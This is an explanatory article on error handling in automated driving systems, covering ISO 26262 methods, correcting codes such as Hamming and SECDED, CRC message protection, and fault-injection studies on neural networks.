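# Error handling in automated driving systems: correcting codes, redundancy, graceful degradation and deactivation to a safe state

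## Faults, errors and the methods ISO 26262 lists for handling them

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole task of driving a vehicle, within stated limits. Error handling is what the system does when part of it goes wrong while the vehicle is moving. It can repair damaged data, try again or switch to another channel, carry on with reduced ability, or stop and switch off. The car industry's main reference for error handling is ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2011 and revised in 2018. Part 6, on software, contains a short list of error handling methods. Engineers devised these methods for electronic hardware and hand-written software, but much of the software in an ADS gets its behavior from training on examples.

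### The parts of an automated driving system

Most designs divide the driving task into stages. Sensors (cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses) provide raw measurements. Perception turns these into a description of the surroundings, which might include a cyclist 18 meters ahead who is drifting left. Prediction estimates where each road user will be over the next few seconds, planning computes a path and a speed, and control converts the plan into commands for steering, brakes and motor. The stages run many times a second, and each uses the previous one's output, so a wrong value in an early stage can lead to a wrong brake command.

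Perception relies heavily on neural networks, and prediction and planning increasingly do too. A neural network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function. It repeats these steps layer after layer until the last layer produces an output, such as the probability that a patch of the image contains a pedestrian. A training procedure sets the weights by running the network on many labeled examples and adjusting the weights slightly after each batch, so that the output moves closer to the label. Software made this way is a learned component. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) distinguishes it from a programmed component, which engineers implement in a programming language.

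Engineers design an ADS for a limited set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions, which the manufacturer states as the system's operational design domain (ODD). An ODD might cover divided highways at up to 100 km/h without snow. The ODD limits what the manufacturer has to test. It also matters during the trip, because if rain turns to snow on such a highway, the vehicle leaves its ODD and the ADS has to respond even though every component is working.

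### From fault to failure

In safety engineering, a fault is a defect, an error is the wrong internal state or value that the defect produces, and a failure is the resulting loss of the required behavior.

Suppose the perception software stores the distance to the car ahead in whole centimeters, so 25 meters is stored as 2,500. A particle of cosmic radiation strikes the memory chip and flips the bit worth 4,096 from 0 to 1. The disturbed memory cell is the fault. The stored value is now 6,596, or almost 66 meters, and this wrong value is the error. The planning software reads it and requests no braking because the gap appears large enough, and the missing braking is the failure.

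The chain stops early if the next radar measurement overwrites the cell before the planning software reads it, because the flipped bit then has no effect. AUTOSAR's *Explanation of Error Handling on Application Level* (2024), a guide from the partnership that standardizes much of the software in cars, states the general condition that a fault does damage only once the system uses the part that contains it. The guide also treats the chain as recursive. When the perception software fails to deliver a correct distance, that failure counts as a fault in the larger system around it, and so on up to the vehicle.

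The origin of a fault largely determines which remedy can work. Random hardware faults occur in individual chips at unpredictable times. *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (Abella, Cazorla and colleagues, 2023) lists radiation and voltage fluctuations among the causes and accepts that careful design cannot eliminate these faults altogether. Systematic faults are mistakes in the design, the code or the manufacturing process. If a programmer has confused feet with meters, every car of that model will go wrong on the same input every time. Microchip's glossary *Abbreviations and Definitions* states that plain redundancy cannot prevent such failures, since both copies contain the same mistake.

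An automated driving system can also create a hazard without any malfunction. When a low sun washes out the camera image, the network can miss a pedestrian even though every chip works and the program runs as written. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) assigns such performance limits to a separate standard, ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). Part 6 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) accordingly covers hazards from malfunctions but not nominal performance, which is how well the system does its job when it works as designed.

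The official vocabulary fits such cases awkwardly. In Part 1, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), an error can arise from a fault or from unforeseen operating conditions, but a failure must be due to a fault. Read strictly, these definitions make the missed pedestrian an error but not a failure. The border between a systematic fault and a performance limit is also not very firm. Salay and colleagues count defects in a training set as faults, so a network that misses wheelchair users because the training images contained none could be classed as either.

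### Automotive Safety Integrity Levels

The care a function needs depends on what happens if it fails. ISO 26262 expresses this as an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest). The ASIL determines how rigorous development must be, including which design, testing and documentation methods ISO recommends. It does not measure how often the finished product fails.

The level comes out of a hazard analysis in which engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales. Ansys' *ISO26262* (2022), a handbook from a maker of engineering software, reproduces them:

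- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that a person may not survive).
- Exposure, the probability of being in the driving situation where the malfunction could do harm, runs from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high).
- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable).

A zero on any scale means that no ASIL is necessary. For the other classes, adding the three class numbers gives the same result as the official lookup table: a sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower is labelled QM, for quality management, which means that ordinary quality processes suffice.

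An ADS that does not brake for stationary traffic on a highway could kill people (S3), the situation is common (E4), and with no driver watching the road hardly anybody can prevent the crash (C3). These ratings add up to 10, which gives ASIL D. With driver assistance, an attentive driver could normally brake in time, so controllability would be C2 and the result ASIL C. Controllability covers only what people or external mechanisms can do, so safety mechanisms built into the system do not count at this stage.

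Every requirement that engineers derive from a safety goal inherits the goal's ASIL, except under ASIL decomposition. As *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains, developers may assign lower levels to two elements if each can satisfy the parent requirement and they are sufficiently independent of each other. For example, they may split an ASIL D requirement into two at ASIL B.

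### The table of 2011

Salay and Czarnecki counted 83 software methods in Part 6 of the first edition. Most are meant to prevent faults or find them before the car is sold. Ten deal with faults that remain when the car is on the road, six by detecting errors and four by handling them. Salay and colleagues reproduce the four as follows.

| | Method | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
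| 1a | Static recovery mechanism | + | + | + | + |
| 1b | Graceful degradation | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| 1c | Independent parallel redundancy | o | o | + | ++ |
| 1d | Correcting codes for data | + | + | + | + |

Two plus signs mean "highly recommended", one means "recommended", and the letter o means that ISO makes no recommendation for or against the method. Static recovery returns the software to a correct state through a procedure fixed in the design, such as repeating a calculation. Graceful degradation gives up some functions to keep those that matter most for safety. Independent parallel redundancy performs a task in two or more separate paths. Correcting codes add bits that let the system locate and repair a limited number of wrong bits.

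Only two rows change with the ASIL. Redundancy changes most, from no recommendation at A and B to the highest grade at D, probably because of its cost, since a second path may need a second processor and a second development team. Correcting codes and static recovery have a single plus at every ASIL.

Salay and colleagues read the last column to mean that an ASIL D item would require independent parallel redundancy on top of graceful degradation. The rules for reading the tables, in clause 4.2 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011), are looser. A number followed by a letter marks an alternative entry. The developer has to apply "an appropriate combination" of the alternatives, should prefer methods with a higher grade, and may use methods that are not in the table, provided that a written rationale shows how the combination meets the requirement. A developer could therefore leave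 redundancy out of an ASIL D design if the rationale were strong enough.

When developers decompose an ASIL D requirement into two ASIL B requirements, the ASIL B grades apply to the software on each side, and the grade for redundancy is "o". This grade makes sense because the decomposition already provides two independent elements.

### The list of 2018

The second edition has no such table. Safety-Critical Rust Consortium's *ISO 26262 vs. Rust Gap Analysis* (2026), which goes through Part 6 table by table to judge how well the programming language Rust meets it, finds tables in clause 7 on notations, design principles and verification, and none on error handling. The methods are now in Note 3 to clause 7.4.12, as a list without grades:

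- deactivation in order to reach and keep a safe state, an operating mode without an unreasonable level of risk;
- static recovery;
- graceful degradation;
- homogeneous redundancy, which runs the same design more than once;
- diverse redundancy, which uses different designs for the same task;
- correcting codes for data;
- access permission management.

The loss of the grades matters because, under the general rules of the 2011 edition, a note is only guidance and is neither a requirement nor an exhaustive list. The developer of an ASIL D system no longer finds two plus signs beside redundancy and must justify it through the safety analysis of that particular design. This leaves developers freer to choose but gives less help to teams that lack expertise.

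Splitting redundancy into two kinds removes an ambiguity in the 2011 footnote, which allowed dissimilar software in the parallel paths but did not require it. Identical and dissimilar paths protect against different faults. *SafeDSE* (2026) makes the same division throughout its catalog of safety architectures. It assigns replication to random hardware faults, which are unlikely to hit both copies at once, and diverse redundancy to systematic faults, which two different designs are less likely to share.

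Deactivation is the oldest idea on the list, but it was added only recently. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, the standard is based on the tacit assumption that a vehicle is safe once a faulty function has switched off. That is reasonable for cruise control with a driver at the wheel, but not for an automated vehicle at highway speed, which still needs something to steer it.

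Access permission management controls which software may use which shared resource, chiefly memory. Safety-critical and ordinary programs often run on one processor, and a bug in an ordinary program, such as a miscalculated address, can overwrite the braking software's data. To prevent this, engineers assign each program its own address ranges and enter them in a hardware unit that checks every access. When a program tries to write outside its ranges, the unit blocks the write and raises an alarm, and the system can then stop or restart the program. Software can also provide part of this protection. ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, from the German electrical industry association, uses the term "silent software" for code that does not disturb other software's memory, for instance because it checks its own index values and pointers before using them. Neither method prevents a program from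 writing a wrong value to an address it is allowed to use, as when the perception software stores an incorrect distance.

A third edition of ISO 26262 is being developed. DIN's *Road vehicles*, the German standards body's record of the project, dates the start of work on Part 6 to October 21, 2024. Part 1 was at the working draft stage by March 3, 2026, according to ISO. A twelve-week ballot on ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2026), the draft of Part 8 on supporting processes, began on October 14, 2026 and runs into January 2027. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), a blog post from the testing company, predicted no release before 2027, which still looks right. The Chinese version of the post, UL's *ISO 26262第三版值得期待的新内容* (2024), expects the new Part 6 to suit machine learning better and include guidance on training data. Until the third edition is released,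 the 2018 edition applies, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), reviewed in 2024, remains the current text of Part 6.

### Detection and the time available

Every method on the list can act only after a signal that something is wrong, except diverse or duplicated paths that mask a wrong value by outvoting it. AUTOSAR divides error handling into detection, isolation (finding the source of the error) and recovery, and notes that the fault itself is often very hard to detect. A system can instead detect the error, which appears as a wrong value, wrong timing, a wrong order of execution or a forbidden access to memory or another resource.

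The six detection methods in the 2011 edition of Part 6 address most of these:

- range checks on inputs and outputs;
- plausibility checks, for example against a second source;
- detection of data errors, for instance with checksums;
- monitoring by an external device;
- monitoring of the order in which the program's steps run;
- diverse software design, in which two different programs compute the same thing and the system compares the results.

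All of these methods miss some faults. ISO gives the example of a system that compares readings from two temperature sensors and treats a difference of 5 °C or more as a fault. If one root cause makes both sensors drift together, the difference stays below 5 °C and the system does not detect the fault.

The system must also detect a fault and react to it within the fault-tolerant time interval, which is the time from the fault's occurrence to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The figures in the following example are invented, but engineers do the same arithmetic. A vehicle is traveling at 30 meters per second (108 km/h) when the main steering channel freezes. According to analysis, the vehicle could leave its lane 500 milliseconds later. A diagnostic test runs every 50 milliseconds, and the system reacts only after three mismatches in a row, so that a single noisy reading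 does not trigger it.

| Time after the fault | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | The steering channel freezes just after a diagnostic test |
| 50 ms | First mismatch |
| 100 ms | Second mismatch |
| 150 ms | Third mismatch, which confirms the fault: detection ends |
| 270 ms | A backup channel has taken over the steering: reaction ends |
| 500 ms | The vehicle could leave its lane if nothing had acted |

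Detection takes 150 milliseconds and reaction 120, which leaves a margin of 230 milliseconds. The vehicle covers about 8 meters before the backup channel has control. If the engineers raise the threshold from three mismatches to eight to reduce false alarms, detection takes 400 milliseconds and the takeover is complete after 520. That is 20 milliseconds too late, although the backup channel works exactly as before. A wrong output that triggers none of the checks is never detected, so a faster reaction does not help.

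At 270 milliseconds the vehicle in the example is under control but not yet in a safe state, because it is driving at full speed with no backup left. ISO calls this emergency operation, which the 2018 edition defines as the operating mode that provides safety from the reaction to a fault until the vehicle reaches a safe state. Emergency operation has its own time limit, which is the longest the vehicle can continue this way without unreasonable risk. If engineers set the limit at 60 seconds, braking gently to a stop at 2 meters per second squared takes 15 seconds and 225 meters, which leaves the ADS 45 seconds to reach a place where it can stop.

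## Correcting codes: repairing wrong bits in memory and messages

Correcting codes are the least drastic method on ISO's list, because after a successful repair the rest of the ADS does not have to react. In the earlier example, a flipped bit turned 25 meters into almost 66, and the vehicle did not brake. A correcting code, which adds a few extra bits to each memory word, would have let the memory hardware restore the flipped bit. The planning software would then have read 25 meters, and the vehicle would have braked.

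### Parity and Hamming distance

The simplest extra bit is a parity bit. The circuit that writes the data counts the ones and adds a bit that makes the total even. The data 1011 contain three ones, so the parity bit is 1 and the memory stores 10111. If any one of the five bits flips, the total becomes odd and the reading circuit detects the error, but it cannot identify which bit flipped. If two bits flip, the total is even again and the circuit misses the error.

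A code allows only some of the possible words, called its codewords, and repairing a wrong bit requires codewords that differ in more places than detecting one does. The Hamming distance between two words of equal length is the number of positions in which they differ, so 1011 and 1101 are at distance 2. It is named after Richard Hamming, who devised a family of correcting codes at Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1950 out of frustration with an unreliable punched card reader. The distance *d* of a code is the smallest Hamming distance between any two of its codewords. A parity bit gives *d* = 2, since changing one data bit also changes the parity bit.

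If *t* bits of a codeword flip, the damaged word is at distance *t* from the original and at least *d* − *t* from every other codeword. A decoder that picks the nearest codeword always finds the original if *t* is smaller than *d* − *t*, so *t* can be at most (*d* − 1)/2, rounded down. Codes of distance 3 or 4 can therefore correct one error, and correcting two requires a distance of at least 5.

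Detecting errors requires less redundancy than correcting them. Turning one codeword into another takes at least *d* bit flips, so a decoder that never attempts a repair detects every error of up to *d* − 1 bits.

### The Hamming code, step by step

Hamming's best-known code stores four data bits in seven and has distance 3. Positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check bits, and the data 1011 go into positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. Each check bit makes the number of ones even in its own group of positions:

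- the bit in position 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7;
- the bit in position 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7;
- the bit in position 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

The data bits in positions 3, 5 and 7 are 1, 0 and 1. The number of ones is already even, so the bit in position 1 is 0. Positions 3, 6 and 7 contain three ones, so the bit in position 2 is 1. Positions 5, 6 and 7 contain two ones, so the bit in position 4 is 0. The codeword is 0110011.

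| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | check | check | data | check | data | data | data |
| Word as written | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Word as read | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 1 | 1 |

Bit 5 then flips, and the decoder repeats the three checks on 0110111. The group of position 1 now has three ones and fails. The group of position 2 has four and passes. The group of position 4 has three and fails. The decoder adds the numbers of the failed checks, 4 + 1 = 5, and flips bit 5 back.

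The sum gives the right position because Hamming assigned each position to whichever of groups 1, 2 and 4 add up to its number. A flip in position 5 therefore disturbs only groups 4 and 1. The method also works if a check bit flips, since a flip in position 2 disturbs only group 2.

### One wrong bit corrected, two detected

When two bits flip, the same decoder adds a third error. If bits 5 and 6 both flip, the decoder receives 0110101. The checks for positions 1 and 2 fail, so it computes 1 + 2 = 3 and flips bit 3, which was correct. The result is a valid codeword for the data 0101. Three of the four data bits are now wrong, and the decoder raises no alarm.

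An eighth bit, a parity bit over the whole word, prevents this. After a single flip, the overall parity is odd and the other checks give the position. After two flips, the overall parity is even but some of the other checks fail, so the decoder leaves the word unchanged and reports an uncorrectable error. Engineers call this code SECDED, for single error correction, double error detection. Its distance is 4, so three flips can still look like one and lead to a wrong repair.

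Longer words need fewer check bits per data bit. Memory usually protects 64 data bits at a time. Each possible position of a flipped bit needs its own pattern of check results, and so does the case of no flip. Six check bits give 64 patterns, which is too few, while seven give 128, enough for the 71 positions of data and check bits plus the case of no flip. The overall parity bit brings the total to 8 check bits for 64 data bits, or 12.5% more memory.

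Correcting codes rely on flips being rare and scattered. One defective chip can damage many neighboring bits, so designers may put each bit of a word on a different chip. Many systems also scrub their memory, which means that the controller periodically reads every word and writes back the repaired version. This removes single flips before a second one can hit the same word.

How the system recovers from an uncorrectable error depends on which data is affected. The weights of a neural network do not change during a trip, so the system can reload them from permanent storage if there is time. A distance that the radar measured 20 milliseconds ago has no second copy, so the software has to wait for the next measurement.

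### Checksums for messages

The computers in a car exchange data over networks on which electrical interference can damage several neighboring bits at once. A cyclic redundancy check (CRC), used only to detect errors, usually protects these messages. The sender treats the message as a binary number, divides it by a fixed shorter number, and sends the remainder with the message. The division uses arithmetic without carries, so subtracting two equal bits gives 0 and subtracting two different bits gives 1.

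In a cyclic redundancy check with the message 1101 and the divisor 1011, the sender appends three zeros, divides 1101000 by 1011, gets the remainder 001 and transmits 1101001. The receiver divides all seven bits by 1011 and accepts the message only if the remainder is zero. If the third bit flips in transit, the receiver divides 1111001, gets the remainder 110 and rejects the message.

In such a short message, the remainder could also identify a single flipped bit, because each of the seven possible flips leaves a different remainder. But a double flip leaves the same remainder as some single flip, so a receiver that attempted repairs would sometimes turn a detectable error into an undetectable one. It is usually better to discard the faulty message, because the sender transmits a fresh value many times a second and losing one message matters little.

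CRCs in practice are 8 to 32 bits long. A badly garbled message leaves an almost random remainder, so an 8-bit CRC fails to detect about one in 256 such messages, and a 32-bit CRC about one in 4.3 billion.

### End-to-end protection in AUTOSAR

A CRC alone does not detect a repeated or missing message. *Overview of Functional Safety Measures in AUTOSAR* (AUTOSAR, 2024) describes a fuller scheme, in which the sending software attaches a header to the data and the receiving software checks it. The check covers everything between them, including faults in the network software. Profile 1, one of several standard formats, combines four mechanisms.

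| Mechanism | How it works | Faults it is meant to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| CRC | 8 bits, computed over the data, the counter and the data ID | corrupted data |
| Counter | 4 bits, which go up by one with each message | repeated, lost, inserted or reordered messages |
| Timeout | the receiver checks whether the counter has moved on | lost or late messages |
| Data ID | 16 bits, known to both sides and included in the CRC but not transmitted | inserted or misdirected messages |

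The short checksum weakens the data ID because there are 65,536 possible IDs but only 256 possible CRC values, so many IDs lead to the same CRC. If a faulty gateway delivers a message to the wrong receiver and the two IDs lead to the same CRC, the receiver accepts the message. Developers can choose IDs that all lead to different CRCs, but then only 255 are available. Profile 4, for longer messages, uses a 32-bit CRC and sends its 32-bit ID in the message.

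*On the Fault Detection Capabilities of AUTOSAR's End-to-End Communication Protection CRC's* (2011) criticized the original specification for giving little information about the share of faults each profile detects. AUTOSAR still requires the developer to show that a profile is good enough for a given network, for example from bit error rates and the number of messages per second. The profiles also contain no time stamps, so they do not guarantee that the data are current.

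The receiver can detect that a message is bad but cannot repair it. Its software can wait for the next message, keep using the last good value, or insert a substitute. Suppose a vehicle is closing in on the car ahead at 10 meters per second and the last good distance was 25 meters. After 50 milliseconds without a good message, the car ahead is half a meter closer than the old value indicates. After half a second, it is 5 meters closer. Because overestimating the distance is dangerous, developers have to limit how long the software may use an old value. When that time runs out, the ADS has to switch to another channel or reduce what it does.

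### What a flipped bit does to a neural network

Bits can flip in a network's weights and intermediate results as in any other numbers in memory, and the harm depends strongly on which bit flips. A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. With exponent *e* and fraction *f* (between 0 and 1), its size is 2^(*e* − 127) × (1 + *f*). For the weight 0.5, the exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary, and the fraction is zero.

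| Flipped bit | The weight 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10^38 |
| lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| sign bit | −0.5 |
| top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| lowest fraction bit | about 0.50000006 |

Flipping the top exponent bit raises the exponent from 126 to 254 and the weight from 0.5 to 2^127. This bit is 0 in every weight with a magnitude below 2, which includes most learned weights, so flipping it nearly always makes the weight enormous. The layer multiplies the weight by an input and adds the product to hundreds of ordinary ones, which then have almost no effect on the sum. A flip in a low fraction bit changes the sum by less than normal rounding often does.

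Car chips often run networks with 8-bit integers instead because that is faster. A single bit flip can then change a value by at most 128 steps on a scale of 256. This prevents such huge jumps in value, but a flip can still turn a large positive weight into a negative one.

### Fault-injection experiments

Researchers measure these effects by fault injection, in which they deliberately corrupt bits while a network runs and compare its output with that of a fault-free run. They mainly look for silent errors, which are wrong outputs that look normal and trigger no fault signal. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2017) was an influential early study. In a retrospective, *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues (2025) explain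 that designers need to know which faults matter for neural networks in particular because duplication, the traditional protection, costs too much.

*A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) assumes that correcting codes or parity already protect the memory, so its experiments flipped bits in the results of calculations instead. The experiments covered eight networks, with 3,000 or 5,000 injected flips each. In six image classifiers, an average of 14.92% of the flips led to a wrong label. In a steering network from the company Comma.ai, 24.98% led to a wrong steering angle, with thresholds for "wrong" that ranged from 15 to 120 degrees. These percentages measure the risk of a wrong output once a flip has occurred. They do not measure how often flips occur.

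A flipped bit in a stored weight affects every camera frame until the system reloads the weights, whereas a flip in a calculation disturbs only one frame. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied flips in the stored weights of openpilot, Comma.ai's open-source driver assistance system. They connected openpilot to the driving simulator CARLA and flipped two bits in the weights of its driving network to see how the simulated car responded. In some runs they chose the weights at random. In others a search program picked the two bits that distorted the planned path most, and in the last set it also timed the flips for a dangerous moment, such as when the gap to the car ahead was short.

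| Flipped bits | Moment | Forward collisions | Side collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0% | 0% |
| in random weights | random | 0% | 0% |
| selected by search | random | 21.5% | 59% |
| selected by search | dangerous | 24.5% | 61% |

The striking contrast is partly due to the experiment's design. The random flips hit only sign bits, whereas the search could choose exponent bits and often did. Truly random flips would occasionally hit a top exponent bit, so they are probably more harmful than the zeros in the table suggest.

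Zhao and colleagues chose double flips because SECDED cannot correct them. This is true only when both flips fall in the same memory word, and even then SECDED detects them. A 64-bit word holds two 32-bit weights, so flips in two different weights will mostly fall in different words, and the memory would correct each one. The collision rates therefore apply to a car without SECDED memory, or to one whose software ignores the memory's error alarm.

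The harm a fault does also depends on which stage of the driving software it hits. In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) ran a complete driving stack on an NVIDIA Jetson Xavier or Orin computer while a workstation simulated the traffic. NVIDIA also used Xavier chips in its Pegasus computer for automated cars, according to *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). Yuan and Kurdahi flipped one, three or five bits in processor registers during car following, sharp turns and overtaking. Faults in perception generally did the least harm, faults in planning more, and faults in control the most, because control commands go directly to the steering and brakes. Tests written by engineers and tests generated by a language model produced the same ranking. So a flip is not necessarily most dangerous in the large perception networks, even though they take up most of the memory and computing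 time.

All three experiments inject isolated bit flips, but real hardware faults can corrupt several bits at once. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) spent over three million simulator hours simulating permanent defects in individual logic gates of an NVIDIA data-center processor. They examined some 600 million corrupted values that had raised no alarm. Of these, 50.68% had become zero, and only 1.01% had become infinite or "not a number", which software can easily catch. Fewer than 40% of the remaining values had a single wrong bit. One faulty gate in the control logic often corrupted 20% to 75% of a processing block's output.

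These results concern permanent defects in data-center processors, not transient radiation faults in car chips, but they are still evidence against relying on SECDED to catch calculation errors. SECDED protects a value only between writing and reading. If the arithmetic unit computes a wrong product, the memory generates check bits that match it, so SECDED doesn't detect the error.

### Range restriction

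Range restriction protects the calculations by limiting their results. It relies on a trained network's intermediate values staying within a fairly stable range. Chen and colleagues call their version Ranger. Before the network goes into use, they run it on a fifth of its training images and record the largest output of each activation layer, which is a layer that applies a simple nonlinear function. Afterwards, the program replaces any value above a layer's recorded maximum with that maximum, without looking for the fault or repeating the calculation.

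Their example shows why checking values only after activation layers is not enough. Suppose the limit is 10 after one activation layer and 1,000 after the next. A pooling step between them, which picks the largest of several neighboring values, should produce 2, but a flipped bit turns this into 1,026. If the program checks only after activation layers, the wrong value spreads through the next calculation before the program cuts it to 1,000, which is still 500 times too large. Pooling can never produce more than its largest input, so the limit of 10 applies to its output too. If the program also checks there, it reduces 1,026 to 10, and the later layers can usually absorb the remaining error.

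Ranger reduced the share of harmful flips from 14.92% to 0.44% in the six classifiers and from 24.98% to 0.49% in Comma.ai's steering network. In one case, a flip had changed the steering angle from 156.58 degrees to −46.47; with Ranger, the network produced 156.91. Ranger added about 0.5% more computation and did not lower accuracy when there were no faults. The reduction was smaller in another steering network, NVIDIA's Dave, from 20.42% to 7.35%. Dave's last step converts the result to an angle with the arctangent function, which is sensitive to small deviations.

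The experiment left out bit flips in the final layer, because those values directly determine the output and limiting them does not help. Chen and colleagues suggest computing that small layer twice. A more serious gap is that Ranger would pass half of the corrupted values found by Tung and colleagues unchanged, because those values were zero, which lies within the normal range of practically every layer.

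### Checksums on matrix products

Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, and a checksum can detect errors in the multiplication. *V-ABFT* (2026) explains this method, called algorithm-based fault tolerance, which relies on the fact that the sum of a row of the product can be computed in two ways.

If the input to a layer is the row (2, 1) and the weight matrix has the rows (1, 3) and (4, 2), the product is (2×1 + 1×4, 2×3 + 1×2) = (6, 8), and its entries add up to 14. Adding up each row of weights first gives the same total, since the row sums are 4 and 6, and 2×4 + 1×6 = 14.

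To locate an error, the program computes another sum, counting entries in the first column once and entries in the second column twice. For the product, this gives 1×6 + 2×8 = 22. Summing each row of the weights the same way gives 7 and 8, and 2×7 + 1×8 is also 22.

Suppose a bit flip turns the 8 into 24. The plain sum of the product becomes 30, which is 16 too high, and the weighted sum becomes 54, which is 32 too high. The plain difference is the size of the error. Dividing the weighted difference by the plain one gives the error's position, 32/16 = 2. The program subtracts 16 from the second entry to restore the 8.

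The checksums act as a correcting code for the matrix multiplication. Unlike range restriction, they restore the correct value and also catch values that have become zero. If developers compute the sums of the weights in advance, the check also detects weights whose bits have since flipped in memory. For a matrix with 1,000 columns, the two checksum columns add only about 0.2% to the computation needed for the multiplication.

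The correction works only if each row has at most one wrong entry. When a control fault ruins large parts of the output, the sums will usually still disagree, but the division no longer gives a meaningful position, and the program has to repeat the calculation. Rounding also makes the two sums differ. Networks often use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can represent only every second whole number between 256 and 512, so the sums seldom match exactly even without a fault. Developers must therefore allow a tolerance large enough to avoid false alarms but small enough to catch real errors. *V-ABFT* adapts the tolerance to the variance of the data, while *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) sets it for bfloat16 from measured false alarms and examines which errors the check then misses.

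The method does not carry over directly to the nonlinear steps of a network, because a nonlinear function of a sum generally differs from the sum of the function's values for each term. *FT-Transformer* (2025) develops protection for attention, which includes such steps. Attention is the operation by which a transformer network weighs the parts of its input against each other. For general processor logic, the main alternative is to execute everything twice and compare the results. *PEEK* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that doing this with two synchronized cores takes more than twice the area and power of one core.

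### A misclassification with correct check bits

None of these methods helps when intact hardware computes a wrong answer. Suppose the perception software stores 1 for a pedestrian and 4 for a traffic sign, and the network misclassifies a pedestrian as a sign. The software writes a 4, and the memory adds the check bits for a 4. If radiation then turns the 4 into a 5, the memory changes it back to a 4. The CRC confirms that the planning software has received a 4, and the checksums on the matrix products match because the hardware multiplied the network's weights correctly.

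A correcting code can repair data only if the check bits were computed while the data were still correct. The light that a pedestrian reflects into a camera carries no check bits, so a code cannot correct a system that classifies the pedestrian as a traffic sign. The mistake also cannot be detected from the output alone, because "traffic sign" is as valid an output as "pedestrian".

Salay and colleagues make the same distinction in their analysis of faults. They regard a random change to a connection in a running network as a conventional fault of the underlying software, and a defect in the training set as specific to machine learning. Correcting codes apply to the conventional kind. ISO 26262 treats "correcting codes for data" as a general method for software, so a design can include them in full and still have no protection against wrong classifications.

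### Error-correcting output codes

Machine learning has a technique that applies Hamming's idea to the classification itself. Thomas Dietterich and Ghulum Bakiri introduced error-correcting output codes in the 1990s. Each class receives a codeword, and developers train a separate yes-or-no classifier for each bit. To classify an image, the program collects all the bits and chooses the class with the nearest codeword. Four classes can have these codewords of seven bits:

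| Class | Codeword |
|---|---|
| pedestrian | 1111111 |
| cyclist | 0000111 |
| car | 0011001 |
| traffic sign | 0101010 |

Any two codewords differ in four positions, so the program can correct an error by one classifier. If the classifiers output 1110111 for a pedestrian, the word differs from the pedestrian's codeword in one position and from every other codeword in at least three. The program therefore chooses "pedestrian" despite the fourth classifier's mistake.

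But the guarantee depends on the classifiers making their mistakes separately. Classifiers 1 to 4 all have to separate pedestrians from cyclists, and if the training images contained few people pushing bicycles, several may fail together when a pedestrian is pushing one. If only the first three fail, the output is 0001111. This word is at distance 3 from "pedestrian" and distance 1 from "cyclist", so the program chooses "cyclist", overriding the fourth classifier, which was right.

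Bits in a memory chip mostly fail independently, especially if designers have spread them over several chips, but classifiers that were trained on the same images and receive the same pixels do not. Longer codewords help little if the added classifiers share the same weakness. Output codes are therefore useful against scattered mistakes, but they set no firm limit on the number of errors per image, so they do not "correct" errors in the same sense as a memory code.

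### Replacing missing sensor data

"Data correction" can also mean replacing sensor values that are missing or look wrong. When a camera frame fails to arrive, the software can reuse the previous one, project each object's position from its recorded movement, or use radar data instead. If a cyclist was 18 meters ahead and the gap was closing at 5 meters per second, the software can assume a gap of 17.5 meters after a tenth of a second.

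Even a modest loss of data can matter. Yuan and Kurdahi dropped a fraction of the frames from ten-frame-per-second cameras and counted how often the simulated vehicle completed its maneuver. The figures below come from the tests engineers wrote by hand.

| Maneuver | 1% of frames lost | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 99.58% | 99.58% | 97.92% | 94.16% |
| Sharp turn | 100% | 99.58% | 96.25% | 88.75% |
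| Overtaking | 97.08% | 87.50% | 73.75% | 54.58% |

A loss of 10% means losing one frame per second on average. That barely disturbs a vehicle following another, where little changes between frames, but it ruins almost half of the overtaking maneuvers. This suggests that replacing lost frames with past ones is likely to work only when the scene changes slowly and predictably, though the experiment did not compare replacement methods.

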